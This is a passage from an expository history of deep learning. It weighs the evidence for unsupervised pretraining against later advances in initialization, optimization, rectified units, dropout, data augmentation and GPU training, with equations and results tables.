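The sigmoid network did little better on the shapes than guessing among the nine classes. Glorot and Bengio saw the outputs of its top hidden layer go to zero almost at once and stay there. They suggested that the lower layers at first compute nothing useful for the task, so the output layer learns to rely on its biases and training pushes the top hidden layer's outputs towards zero. A sigmoid unit is saturated when its output is near zero, unlike a tanh unit, whose curve is steepest there, and this saturation blocks the error signal that would have improved the lower layers. With four hidden layers, the top one slowly came out of saturation after about 100 epochs, but with five it never did. Sigmoid networks that started from pretrained weights didn't have this problem, presumably because their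 lower layers were useful from the start.

In tanh networks with initial weights drawn from the usual range, the layers saturated one after another, beginning with the lowest. Glorot and Bengio could not explain why. Their variance calculation applies only to the start of training, when the units are still nearly linear.

### How much the weak baseline matters

These results cast doubt on some of the evidence for pretraining. Erhan and colleagues had compared pretraining with random weights from the narrow range in sigmoid networks, which was the worst combination in the table. Their test with resampled weights doesn't remove the doubt, because it covered only networks with one or two hidden layers.

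Glorot and Bengio's results cast the most doubt on the earlier finding that five-layer networks failed without pretraining. They trained five tanh layers on MNIST without it, and even five sigmoid layers with the usual range of initial weights reached 2.21% test error. They chose their learning rates after 5 million updates of ten images each, or about 1,000 passes through the MNIST training set, compared with 50 in the earlier experiments. Part of the apparent effect of depth was probably due to the units, the initial weights and the length of training. The same doubt applies to the wide spread of results among deep networks without pretraining, and to the InfiniteMNIST run in which three hidden layers did worse than one.

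The evidence for regularization holds up better. Pretraining had helped even networks with a single hidden layer. Without it, networks with two or three hidden layers fitted the training set at least as well but did worse on new digits. A wider range of initial weights might have helped the networks without pretraining fit the training set faster, but it's not clear why that would have improved their results on new digits.

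### Deep autoencoders with a second-order optimizer

In *Deep learning via Hessian-free optimization*, Martens (2010) trained Hinton and Salakhutdinov's three deep autoencoders from random weights by replacing gradient descent with a Hessian-free optimizer. He thought gradient descent was failing because of the shape of the loss surface, parts of which could look like poor local minima without being minima.

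The loss $\frac{1}{2}(100x^2 + y^2)$, for example, forms a long valley, steep along $x$ and nearly flat along $y$. With a learning rate above 0.02, gradient descent overshoots further in $x$ at every step. A rate of 0.01 brings $x$ to zero in one step but reduces $y$ by only 1% per step, so $y$ takes about 460 steps to shrink to a hundredth of its starting value. In a network with much greater differences in steepness, progress can be so slow that training seems to have stopped.

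Newton's method divides the slope in each direction by the curvature, the rate at which the slope changes, and so reaches the bottom of this valley in one step. Martens argued that this division also helps with vanishing gradients. Gradients in the lower layers are small relative to those at the top, but the curvature there shrinks in a similar way, so dividing by it restores steps of a sensible size.

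The obstacle is the Hessian, the matrix of all second derivatives. The autoencoder for curves has about 840,000 weights, so its Hessian has some 700 billion entries. Hessian-free optimization never writes the matrix down. It needs only the product of the Hessian $H$ with a direction $d$, which costs one extra gradient:

$$Hd = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0}\frac{\nabla f(\theta + \epsilon d) - \nabla f(\theta)}{\epsilon}$$

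Here $f$ is the loss and $\theta$ the weights. The conjugate gradient method, an old technique for minimising quadratic functions, can find a good step using only such products.

Off-the-shelf versions of this method didn't work on neural networks, so Martens replaced the Hessian with a related matrix that never has negative curvature and limited the size of each step where the quadratic approximation was unreliable. He also started each search from the result of the previous one, which improved performance by an order of magnitude. Training rarely took more than 200 steps, compared with tens of thousands for stochastic gradient descent, though a single step could require hundreds of matrix-vector products.

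Martens also used a sparse random initialization, in which each unit gets only 15 nonzero incoming weights, whatever the size of the layer below. The weights can then be fairly large without saturating the unit, and different units respond to different inputs.

The table gives his average squared reconstruction errors, with training error first and test error second. For the 2006 method, he reran Hinton and Salakhutdinov's code for much longer than they had. He could not reproduce their result for faces, so that entry is their published test error.

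| Images | Pretraining, 2006 method | Pretraining, Hessian-free | Random weights, Hessian-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curves | 0.74 / 0.82 | 0.10 / 0.21 | 0.11 / 0.20 |
| Digits | 2.31 / 2.72 | 1.63 / 2.46 | 1.64 / 2.78 |
| Digits, weight penalty | 2.07 / 2.61 | 1.60 / 2.28 | 1.75 / 2.55 |
| Faces | – / 124 | – | 55.4 / 139 |
| Faces, weight penalty | – | – | 60.6 / 122 |

On the curves, Martens's autoencoder without pretraining had about a quarter of the test error of the one trained by the 2006 method. Adding pretraining to his optimizer barely changed the training error on curves or on digits without a weight penalty. But it lowered the test error on digits from 2.78 to 2.46, and a weight penalty didn't remove this advantage. Pretraining also made his optimizer faster. So a good optimizer could fit the training set without pretraining, but pretraining still helped with new digits.

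### Momentum and the scale of the weights

Hessian-free optimization is complicated, and researchers soon found that much simpler methods could train the same networks. In 2011, Olivier Chapelle and Dumitru Erhan, who had led the Montréal study of pretraining, trained the deep autoencoder with tanh units, initial weights drawn from Glorot and Bengio's range, and plain stochastic gradient descent. Their training error on the curves was 0.16, compared with 0.74 for the pretrained network in Martens's rerun.

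Sutskever, Martens and colleagues (2013), in *On the importance of initialization and momentum in deep learning*, then closed most of the remaining gap with momentum, a technique that Boris Polyak had published in 1964. Momentum keeps a running velocity $v$ and moves the weights by it:

$$v_{t+1} = \mu v_t - \varepsilon\nabla f(\theta_t), \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + v_{t+1}$$

The learning rate is $\varepsilon$, and $\mu$ determines how much of the old velocity carries over. If the gradient keeps pointing the same way, the steps grow until they are $1/(1-\mu)$ times as long as without momentum, or 100 times for $\mu = 0.99$. If the gradient flips sign at every step, as when gradient descent bounces between the walls of a valley, the steps settle at about half their normal length. Momentum therefore speeds up progress along the valley floor, much as a second-order method does, without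 computing curvature.

Sutskever and colleagues got their best results with Yurii Nesterov's variant of momentum, which computes the gradient at the point where the velocity would carry the weights and so corrects an overshoot sooner. They raised $\mu$ gradually from 0.5 in the first 250 updates to a maximum as high as 0.999, then lowered it to 0.9 for the last 1,000 of 750,000 updates. The networks had sigmoid units and used Martens's sparse initialization. The table gives their training errors.

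| Optimizer, from random weights | Curves | Digits | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic gradient descent, no momentum | 0.48 | 2.1 | 36.4 |
| Nesterov momentum, best setting | 0.074 | 0.73 | 7.7 |
| Hessian-free, Martens 2010 | 0.11 | 1.40 | 12.0 |
| Hessian-free, improved version | 0.058 | 0.69 | 7.5 |

Training with momentum gave lower errors than Martens had published, though Sutskever and colleagues warn that his networks had a weight penalty and theirs did not. The errors were close to those from an improved version of his method. Even without momentum, the error on the curves was lower than that of the pretrained network in Martens's rerun, and the error on digits was about the same.

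Training depended heavily on the scale of the initial weights. On the curves dataset, doubling the scale raised the training error from 0.074 to 0.083, and quadrupling it raised the error to 0.35. Halving it raised the error to 16, more than 200 times as high, which meant the network had learned practically nothing. An autoencoder could therefore look untrainable, even with a good optimizer, because its initial weights were a little too small.

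Sutskever and colleagues concluded that earlier attempts to train deep networks from random weights had "likely failed due to poor initialization schemes", and they gave Hinton and Salakhutdinov's 2006 initialization as an example. Hinton co-wrote this criticism, and Bengio had co-written the earlier one from Montréal. Sutskever and colleagues reported only training errors and didn't try momentum with pretrained weights, so their experiments leave open whether pretraining would still have helped on new images.

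### Orthogonal weights in deep linear networks

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks*, explained mathematically how pretraining speeds up learning in deep linear networks, which are simple enough to solve. Each unit in such a network outputs the weighted sum of its inputs without applying a nonlinear function. The whole network can compute only what a single layer could, but depth still affects how it learns, because the gradient for each layer depends on the weights of all the others.

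For suitable starting weights, learning splits into independent modes, each of which links one pattern in the input to one pattern in the output. If the data call for a link of strength $s$ and layer $i$ contributes a factor $a_i$, the loss for that mode is proportional to

$$(s - a_1 a_2 \cdots a_D)^2$$

The gradient for $a_1$ contains the product of all the other factors. In a network with five layers of weights, that product is 1 if every factor is 1, but only 0.0001 if every factor is 0.1, in which case learning barely starts. Saxe and colleagues showed that if the modes start out separate and with a strength of around 1, the number of training steps stays bounded however deep the network is.

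Pretraining can find such weights. A linear autoencoder learns to reproduce its input, so the factors approach 1, and its weights line up with the principal components of the data. These components are also separate modes of the labelled task only if the directions in which the inputs vary most match the directions that matter for the labels. Saxe and colleagues found that this roughly holds on MNIST. Their condition is an exact version, for linear networks, of Bengio and colleagues' warning that pretraining can't help when the inputs have little to do with the labels.

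Random orthogonal matrices give the same speed-up without pretraining. An orthogonal matrix satisfies $W^TW = I$, so it rotates or reflects its input and leaves every length unchanged. Any product of orthogonal matrices is also orthogonal, so a signal can cross any number of linear layers without growing or shrinking. Drawing the weights independently with the right variance preserves lengths only on average. For comparison, if a number starts at 1 and each layer multiplies it by either 1.5 or 0.5 with equal chance, its average stays at 1, but after 20 layers a typical value is $(1.5 \times 0.5)^{10} \approx 0.06$ and a few values are enormous. In the same way, a deep stack of independently drawn weights strongly amplifies a few directions and nearly erases the rest, including most of the error signal.

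Saxe and colleagues trained linear networks of up to 100 layers on MNIST and counted the steps until the training error fell below a threshold. The number of steps grew with depth when the networks started from independent random weights with the right variance, but not when they started from pretrained weights. Networks that started from random orthogonal weights took the same number of steps as pretrained ones at each depth.

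The result concerns only the speed of learning, since all these networks eventually reach the same solution. Saxe and colleagues found that orthogonal weights with the right overall scale also carry error signals well through 100 layers of tanh units. But they add that at around six layers, the depth of large systems at the time, the advantage over well-scaled independent weights is modest.

Saxe and colleagues reviewed other groups' evidence and argued that pretraining was still useful, though no longer necessary for good results. Pretrained networks learned faster than networks with carefully chosen random weights, under both Hessian-free optimization and stochastic gradient descent. Given enough time, the randomly initialized networks caught up on the training set, but in several of these studies the pretrained networks still did better on new data. Saxe and colleagues considered it unclear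 whether pretraining would also help when combined with momentum, convolutional networks or large labelled datasets, because the studies they cited for these had not tried it.

### Rectified units

Well-chosen initial weights keep the signal from fading at the start of training, but sigmoid and tanh units can still saturate later. The rectified unit, or ReLU, outputs its total $u$ if that is positive and zero otherwise:

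$$f(u) = \max(0, u)$$

A rectified unit has a slope of 1 whenever it is active, however large its total input. Along a path of five active rectified units, the slopes multiply to 1, compared with at most 1/1024 for five sigmoid units. An inactive unit has a slope of zero and passes no gradient back. The weights along the path also multiply the gradient, so their scale still affects its size.

Rectified units were first used in this line of work to improve pretraining. Nair and Hinton (2010), in *Rectified Linear Units Improve Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, wanted the hidden units of an RBM to represent intensity, which a unit that is only on or off cannot do. They replaced each binary unit with an infinite set of copies that share its weights but have increasingly negative biases. If the biases are −0.5, −1.5, −2.5 and so on, a total input of $u = 3$ turns on about 3.05 copies on average,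 and $u = -3$ turns on about 0.05. The average number of active copies is therefore close to $\max(0, u)$, so a single rectified unit with some added noise can approximate the whole set with little computation. RBMs with these units learned better features than RBMs with binary units for recognising the toys in NORB and for deciding whether two photographs show the same person.

Glorot, Bordes and Bengio (2011), in *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks*, trained ordinary deep networks of rectified units with and without pretraining. To test whether inactive units block learning, they also tried the softplus, $\log(1+e^u)$, a smooth version of the rectified unit that never reaches zero. On NORB without pretraining, they made the softplus sharper in several steps, and the test error fell each time, from 17.68% for the ordinary softplus to 16.40% for the rectified unit. They suggested that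 a hard zero does not hurt training as long as some units in each layer are active and can carry the error signal.

About half the hidden units in a rectified network output zero right after initialization. In the networks that Glorot and colleagues trained, the share was between 68% and 83%, partly because they had added a small penalty on activity. This penalty is also a regularizer, so rectification may not account for all of the networks' success.

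### Where the gap closed

Most of their networks had three hidden layers of 1,000 units, and they pretrained them as denoising autoencoders. MNIST and CIFAR-10 each had 50,000 training images. The two larger datasets were a version of NORB with cluttered backgrounds and about 233,000 training images, and NISTP, with almost 82 million distorted images of letters and digits in 62 classes. The table gives test errors in per cent.

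| Units | Pretraining | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | NISTP | NORB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectified | yes | 1.20 | 49.96 | 32.86 | 16.46 |
| Rectified | no | 1.43 | 50.86 | 32.64 | 16.40 |
| Tanh | yes | 1.16 | 50.79 | 35.89 | 17.66 |
| Tanh | no | 1.57 | 52.62 | 36.46 | 19.29 |
| Softplus | yes | 1.17 | 49.52 | 33.27 | 19.19 |
| Softplus | no | 1.77 | 53.20 | 35.48 | 17.68 |

Glorot and colleagues say that pretraining barely improved rectified networks. This is true on NISTP and NORB, where rectified networks did marginally better without pretraining and also beat pretrained tanh networks. On the two smaller datasets, rectified units only roughly halved the benefit of pretraining, from 0.41 to 0.23 percentage points on MNIST and from 1.83 to 0.90 on CIFAR-10. Pretraining still removed about one error in six on MNIST, although this difference is close to the margin of error the Montréal group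 had reported for such results.

The gap thus closed where labelled images were plentiful. Because the four datasets also differ in other ways, Glorot and colleagues varied the number of labels within one of them, NORB, pretraining on all its images each time. Pretraining helped the rectified network a great deal when there were few labels. The benefit shrank as they added labels, and with the full set the network did equally well without pretraining. The tanh network benefited from pretraining however many labels they used.

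Nair and Hinton had come to a different conclusion on NORB, where, as Glorot and colleagues report, their rectified network had an error below 16% with pretraining and 17.6% without it. Glorot and colleagues attributed the disagreement to differences in the kind of pretraining and the datasets. Their own network without pretraining did better than Nair and Hinton's unpretrained network, but slightly worse than the pretrained one.

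Rectified units were also awkward to pretrain. When a rectified output unit reconstructs a positive value as zero, its gradient is zero, so training can't correct the error. Glorot and colleagues tried four ways around this and used one for images and another for text. Training from random weights avoided the problem. Speech researchers soon trained deep rectified networks this way too, including Maas, Hannun and Ng in *Rectifier Nonlinearities Improve Neural Network Acoustic Models* (2013).

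Glorot and colleagues also trained networks to predict a restaurant's star rating from the text of a review, using 10,000 labelled reviews and 300,000 unlabelled ones. A pretrained rectified network with three hidden layers had a root mean squared error of 0.746 stars, while the same network without pretraining never got below 0.833. A pretrained network with one hidden layer reached 0.807, so with this few labels, one pretrained layer did better than three layers trained from random weights.

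## Dropout, larger training sets and GPUs

By 2011 researchers could train deep networks from random weights, but pretrained networks still did better on new examples when labels were scarce. To match them without pretraining, researchers needed other ways to prevent overfitting. They could switch off units at random during training (dropout), distort the training images so that the network rarely received the same one twice, or collect many more labels. All of these need much more computation, which graphics processors (GPUs) made practical.

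### How dropout works

Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012), in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, proposed dropout to stop hidden units from relying on each other too much. In an ordinary network, a unit can learn a feature that is useful only in combination with several specific other units. Such combinations often fit the training set well and then fail on new examples. Dropout breaks them up as follows:

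1. For each training example, leave out every hidden unit with probability 0.5. It often helps to leave out some of the inputs too, for instance a random 20% of the pixels.
2. Run the example through the remaining units and backpropagate the error through them. The missing units learn nothing from this example.
3. Put all the units back and make a new random selection for the next example.
4. At test time, use all the hidden units but halve their outgoing weights, because about twice as many are now active as during training.

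Suppose a layer has four hidden units with outputs 0.8, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.4, and their weights to a unit in the next layer are 1, −1, 2 and 0.5. With all four units present, the next unit's total is 2. If dropout removes the last two, the total is 0.6, and if it removes the first two, the total is 1.4. The average over all 16 combinations of kept and removed units is 1, which is the total the network computes at test time with all units present and the weights halved.

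Dropout is also a way to average many networks with little computation. Averaging the predictions of separately trained networks usually lowers the test error, but it requires training and running every network. A layer of 800 units has $2^{800}$ possible selections of units to keep, so dropout trains a different network on practically every example, and all these networks share their weights.

For a network with one hidden layer, the halved weights give an exact average of a certain kind. The output layer turns its totals $t_1, t_2, \dots$ into probabilities with the softmax function,

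$$p_c = \frac{e^{t_c}}{\sum_k e^{t_k}}, \qquad \log p_c = t_c - \log\sum_k e^{t_k}$$

The last term is the same for every class $c$, so averaging $\log p_c$ over all the selections gives the average total for $c$ plus a constant. Halving the weights also gives the average totals. The test-time network therefore predicts the geometric mean of all the dropout networks' probabilities, rescaled to add up to one.

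Rescaling the geometric means to add up to one never lowers them, because a geometric mean is never larger than the ordinary mean, and the ordinary means already add up to one. The full network therefore gives the correct answer a log probability at least as high as the dropout networks do on average. With several hidden layers the argument no longer holds exactly, but Hinton and colleagues found that halving the weights gave very similar results to averaging many dropout networks.

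They also replaced the usual penalty, which pulls every weight towards zero, with a limit of 15 on the squared length of each unit's incoming weights. If an update took the squared length to 60, they halved all the unit's incoming weights, which brought it back to 15. This let them start with a very large learning rate and lower it gradually, which they say significantly improved the results. Some of the gain they reported for dropout may therefore have come from the new learning rates.

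### Dropout with and without pretraining

Hinton and colleagues tried dropout on permutation-invariant MNIST, starting some networks from random weights and others from pretrained weights. The pretrained networks were a DBN with hidden layers of 500, 500 and 2,000 units, and a deep Boltzmann machine. A deep Boltzmann machine is a related model whose connections run in both directions between all neighbouring layers. The table gives the number of errors on the 10,000 test digits. The last row is an average over five networks.

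| Initial weights | Ordinary backpropagation | Dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 160 | about 110 |
| Pretrained DBN | 118 | 92 |
| Pretrained deep Boltzmann machine | 95 | 79 |

Without pretraining, a network trained with dropout on only its hidden units made about 130 errors on MNIST. Applying dropout to the pixels as well reduced this to about 110, fewer than the 118 made by the fine-tuned DBN. This supports Erhan and colleagues' view that pretraining acted mostly as a regularizer on MNIST, since another regularizer improved results at least as much.

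Pretraining still helped when combined with dropout. The DBN with dropout made 18 fewer errors than the network that started from random weights. The deep Boltzmann machine made 79 errors, which in July 2012 was a record on the benchmark that had revived deep networks, among methods that used no prior knowledge of images or added training data. To keep the pretrained features, the researchers had to fine-tune with a small learning rate and no limit on the weights.

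The comparison is fairly rough. Hinton and colleagues took 160 errors as the best published result for a standard network, but Glorot and colleagues had already reported 143 errors (1.43%) for rectified networks without pretraining. Against that baseline, dropout and the new learning rates removed about 33 errors rather than 50. The randomly initialized networks also differed in size from the pretrained ones, with two or three hidden layers of 800 to 2,000 units each, and they trained for 3,000 passes through the data, compared with 1,000 for the pretrained DBN.

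Dropout also changed what the networks learned. In a network with two hidden layers of 500 units and no pretraining, the first-layer features looked like pen strokes, while those from ordinary backpropagation were hard to interpret. Erhan and colleagues had seen stroke detectors in the first layer of a pretrained DBN. Leaving out random pixels also resembles training a denoising autoencoder, but the network has to classify the digit instead of restoring the missing pixels. Labels seem able to produce similar features if training prevents units from depending on particular other units.

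Hinton and colleagues report more varied gains on other tasks. Dropout lowered the error from 31.05% to 29.62% in classifying news stories and from 16.6% to 15.6% on CIFAR-10. The largest gain was on ImageNet, a collection of millions of labelled photographs, where dropout cut a large convolutional network's error on 1,000 categories from 48.6% to 42.4%.

### GPUs and the size of pretrained networks

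A GPU has many simple processing cores that carry out the same arithmetic on different numbers at once. Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) recount in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* that researchers had run small supervised networks on GPUs by 2005, but with modest speed-ups. The work was awkward because they had to rewrite every calculation as a series of graphics operations until 2007, when the chip maker NVIDIA released CUDA, a language for programming its GPUs directly.

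Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, used CUDA to speed up pretraining. Computing the hidden probabilities of an RBM for a batch of images is mostly one large matrix multiplication, and so are the other steps of contrastive divergence. GPUs do this very fast once the data is in their memory. Multiplying two 1,000 by 1,000 matrices took about 20 milliseconds, and 99.5% of that time was spent copying data. Raina and colleagues therefore kept the weights on the GPU throughout training and copied the images over in large groups.

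The table gives the time they needed to train RBMs of different sizes on a million examples.

| Visible × hidden units | Weights | Dual-core processor | GPU | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 576 × 1,024 | 0.6 million | 8 minutes | 39 seconds | 12.9 |
| 1,024 × 4,096 | 4.2 million | 50 minutes | 3 minutes | 16.2 |
| 2,304 × 16,000 | 37 million | 26 hours | 23 minutes | 68.0 |
| 4,096 × 11,008 | 45 million | 35 hours | 29 minutes | 72.6 |

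The GPU helped most with the largest models, because large matrices use all its cores. Training the largest RBM on ten million examples would have taken about two weeks on the ordinary processor and five hours on the GPU. Raina and colleagues could also train a DBN with four hidden layers and 96 million weights, nearly 60 times as many as the digit network of 2006. They say a network of this size took about a day to train instead of several weeks. Each unit was connected to only a patch of the image, which made the matrices smaller and limited the speed-up to about tenfold.

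They hoped that larger models trained on more data would perform much better, but they measured only speed, so their experiments don't show whether the extra 94 million weights improved performance. The speed-up was also not specific to pretraining. Backpropagation also consists largely of matrix multiplications, so anyone with the same graphics card could train a large network with labels and skip pretraining.

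### A plain network on distorted digits

Cireşan's group in Lugano did this in 2010 with the same model of graphics card, a GTX 280. Pretraining, convolutional layers and combinations of classifiers had all become common on MNIST, and the group asked whether any of these were necessary. They suspected that plain deep networks might only need more training than anyone had been able to give them.

They trained fully connected networks with tanh units and random initial weights, using ordinary backpropagation without momentum. To prevent overfitting, they used data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images with the same labels. Before each pass through the training set, they applied new distortions to every digit. They stretched or shrank each digit by up to 15–20%, rotated or slanted it by up to 15 degrees, and bent it with a random elastic distortion that imitates small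 involuntary hand movements. They rotated and slanted 1s and 7s only half as much because the two are easy to confuse.

| Hidden layers | Weights | Training time | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000, 500 | 1.3 million | 23 hours | 0.49% |
| 1,500, 1,000, 500 | 3.3 million | 44 hours | 0.46% |
| 2,000, 1,500, 1,000, 500 | 6.7 million | 67 hours | 0.41% |
| 2,500, 2,000, 1,500, 1,000, 500 | 12.1 million | 114.5 hours | 0.35% |
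| nine layers of 1,000 | 8.9 million | 108 hours | 0.44% |

The best network got only 35 of the 10,000 test digits wrong, and its second guess was correct for 30 of them. The GPU ran the network's calculations 40 times faster than an ordinary processor, which would have needed about six months to train it.

This 0.35% and the 1.25% of the 2006 deep belief net come from different tasks, so they aren't directly comparable. The deep belief net was tested on permutation-invariant MNIST, which doesn't allow rotating or bending digits because doing so requires knowing which pixels are next to each other. The distortions also add knowledge that the 60,000 original images don't contain, namely that a slightly bent 7 is still a 7.

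Much of the improvement came from that knowledge. A network with one hidden layer of 800 units had an error of about 1.6% when trained on the original digits, and 0.70% when Patrice Simard and colleagues trained it on distorted ones in 2003. The larger networks and longer training of 2010 then halved the error again. The fair comparison for the 2010 result is with other methods that use the layout of the pixels, such as Simard's convolutional network, at 0.40%, and Ranzato and colleagues' partly pretrained network, at 0.39%.

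Cireşan and colleagues call their result significantly better than both, but their network misclassified only four or five fewer digits. Even if it had corrected four of the earlier network's mistakes and made no new ones, a difference at least that lopsided in either direction would occur by chance one time in eight. The result does show that a plain network without pretraining could match the best methods on MNIST.

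This seems to conflict with Erhan and colleagues' experiment on InfiniteMNIST, where networks without pretraining did worse with three hidden layers than with one, even when trained on 10 million distorted digits. One difference is that Cireşan and colleagues trained their networks for longer. They count more than $10^{15}$ weight updates per network, which for 12 million weights means more than 80 million images.

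The initial weights were probably better too. Cireşan and colleagues drew them uniformly between −0.05 and 0.05, and their scaled tanh units have a slope of about 1.14 at the midpoint. According to Glorot and Bengio's variance calculation, a layer with 1,000 inputs then multiplies the variance of the signal by

$$1{,}000 \times \frac{0.05^2}{3} \times 1.14^2 \approx 1.1$$

With ordinary tanh units and the usual range of weights, the factor is 1/3, but the signal could pass through even Cireşan and colleagues' network with nine hidden layers almost unchanged at the start of training. They credit the size of their networks, the distorted images and the graphics card, but these might not have been enough without suitable initial weights.

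Dan Cireșan and his colleagues didn't pretrain any of their own networks for comparison, so pretraining might still have saved some time or prevented a few errors. They thought the growth of computing power might matter more than advances in algorithms. In a follow-up, *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (2011), they averaged the outputs of several such networks, each trained on digits with a different correction for width and slant. This gave better results on MNIST than all earlier published methods, including those that used pretraining.

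### Two large image networks

By then MNIST was too easy to show which approach would work on photographs. In 2012 two groups presented very large networks for recognising objects in ImageNet. Quoc Le, Andrew Ng and their collaborators at Stanford and Google used unsupervised pretraining, and Hinton's group in Toronto did not.

In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) tested whether a network could learn to detect faces without labels. They trained a sparse autoencoder with nine layers and a billion weights on single frames from 10 million YouTube videos. Each unit received input from only a small region of the layer below, but unlike in a convolutional network, units at different positions had their own weights. They trained all the layers together on the sum of their separate objectives, so the pretraining was unsupervised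 but not greedy or layerwise.

They then tested each unit as a face detector on 37,000 images, of which about 35% showed faces. The best unit classified 81.7% of them correctly. Always answering "no face" would have scored 64.8%, and the best unit in the same network with random weights scored 67.0%. When they removed the frames with detectable faces from the training set, the best unit's score fell to 72.5%, so the original unit had learned about faces from the videos. Other units responded to cat faces and human bodies.

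For object recognition, they pretrained the network on video frames and ImageNet photographs, added an output layer, and fine-tuned the whole network on labelled images. As a control, they trained the same network from random weights. The table gives the share of images each method put in exactly the right category.

| Task | Best earlier result | Random weights | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 10,000 categories, 9 million images | 16.7% | 16.1% | 19.2% |
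| About 22,000 categories, 14 million images | 9.3% | 13.6% | 15.8% |

Le and colleagues emphasised the improvement from 9.3% to 15.8%, a relative gain of 70%. But two-thirds of that gain came from the large network, which scored 13.6% when trained from random weights. Pretraining added the remaining 2.2 points. On the smaller task, pretraining added 3.1 points, enough to beat the best earlier result, which the network had narrowly missed without it.

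The Toronto network, AlexNet, learned only from labelled images. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, describes a network with five convolutional layers, three fully connected layers and 60 million weights. They entered a version of it in the 2012 ImageNet competition, which had about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. AlexNet's top-5 error, the share of images for which the correct category was not among its five best guesses, was 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

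| | AlexNet | Le and colleagues' network |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 60 million | 1 billion |
| Hardware | 2 GPUs | 1,000 machines with 16,000 cores |
| Training time | 5 to 6 days | 3 days for the video frames |
| Unlabelled images | none | 10 million video frames, plus ImageNet photographs |
| Labelled images | 1.2 million | half of 9 or 14 million, the rest held out |
| Result | 15.3% top-5 error, 1,000 categories | 15.8% accuracy, 22,000 categories |

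The two results are not comparable, because picking the right category out of 22,000 in one guess is far harder than picking it out of 1,000 in five. The hardware is easier to compare. *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* describes a choice between "scaling out" over many machines and "scaling up" with GPUs. Many university groups could afford two graphics cards, even though few could borrow a thousand machines.

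Overfitting was still a serious problem for AlexNet, even with 1.2 million labelled images. To limit it, Krizhevsky and colleagues combined data augmentation with dropout, neither of which needs unlabelled data. They trained on random 224-by-224-pixel sections of each 256-by-256-pixel image and on their mirror images, which multiplied the number of possible training images by 32 × 32 × 2 = 2,048. They say they would otherwise have had to use a much smaller network. They also varied the colours to imitate changes in lighting, which lowered the top-1 error rate by more than one percentage point. They used dropout in two of the fully connected layers. Dropout roughly doubled the number of training steps, so it was practical only because the rest of training was fast enough.

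Rectified units sped up training. A smaller convolutional network reached 25% training error on CIFAR-10 six times faster with them than with tanh units. Krizhevsky and colleagues say they could not have experimented with networks as large as theirs using the older units.

In 2006 Hinton argued for pretraining on the grounds that labels contain too little information to determine a network's weights. By that measure, ImageNet's labels were little better. A choice among 1,000 categories supplies about 10 bits, so 1.2 million labels supply about 12 million bits. That is 0.2 bits for each of AlexNet's weights, compared with about 0.12 bits from MNIST for each weight of the 2006 network. AlexNet still needed another source of information, but much of it came from convolutional layers and altered copies of the training images, which build in what people already know about photographs.

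AlexNet's winning entry averaged the predictions of seven networks. Two of these had first been pretrained with labels on the whole of ImageNet, 15 million images in 22,000 categories, which included images outside the competition's training set. The result shows that a network could win without unsupervised pretraining, but not how much unsupervised pretraining would have added.

In a prologue to the 2017 reprint of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton wrote that many researchers had wrongly concluded that learning a deep network from random weights was too difficult. In their view, researchers had needed far more labelled data and "hugely more computation". This explanation is convincing for photograph recognition, but it doesn't account for the deep autoencoders of 2006, which need no labels and had failed because of their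 initial weights and optimizer.

### Pretraining when labels are scarce

*An Analysis of Unsupervised Pre-training in Light of Recent Advances* (Paine, Khorrami and colleagues, 2014) compares pretraining with dropout and data augmentation in the same convolutional networks of rectified units. The two large networks don't provide that comparison.

They trained a convolutional autoencoder one layer at a time, keeping the lower layers fixed, and each new layer had to help reconstruct the original image. The encoder used rectified units. The decoder was linear, which avoided the problem Glorot and colleagues had with rectified output units getting stuck at zero. To keep the autoencoder from copying its input, they fixed all its biases at zero, which other researchers had recently found to work without further regularization.

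They always pretrained on all 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 but varied how many of the labels the network could use afterwards. With 1,000 labels, or 50 unlabelled images for each labelled one, a network trained from random weights without regularization classified 44.3% of the test images correctly. Pretraining alone added 4.09 percentage points, data augmentation with shifted and mirrored images added 2.67, and dropout added 0.59.

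Together, the three methods added 15.86 points, more than twice the sum of their separate gains. Paine and colleagues found that combining pretraining with either of the other methods also added more than the sum of the two separate gains. With this few labels, pretraining and the newer regularizers therefore complemented each other. Perhaps dropout works better when the units start with useful features, since 1,000 labels are not enough to learn many features from scratch.

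The benefit shrank quickly as they added labels. With all 50,000 labels, or one unlabelled image for each labelled one, pretraining lowered the accuracy by 0.67 points. They ran a second comparison to match earlier work on tanh networks, and in that one pretraining still helped a little with all the labels:

| Labelled images | Unlabelled per labelled image | Random weights | Pretrained | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
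| 1,000 | 50 | 47.01% | 55.45% | 8.44 |
| 5,000 | 10 | 64.76% | 68.42% | 3.66 |
| 10,000 | 5 | 73.30% | 74.06% | 0.76 |
| 50,000 | 1 | 82.73% | 83.64% | 0.91 |

An accuracy of about 80% on 10,000 test images has a standard error of 0.4 points, so neither the 0.67-point loss nor the 0.91-point gain is strong evidence of an effect. Pretraining probably makes little difference on CIFAR-10 when every image has a label. Their best network on the full dataset, with augmentation and dropout, scored 86.70% without pretraining and 86.44% with it, while the best purely supervised methods of the time scored more than 91%.

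Pretraining still helped networks with rectified units when labels were few. With 1,000 labels, it improved Paine and colleagues' network by 8.44 points, compared with 3.22 points for a tanh network in the earlier work. Paine and colleagues had also changed the autoencoder, so the difference isn't due to the units alone.

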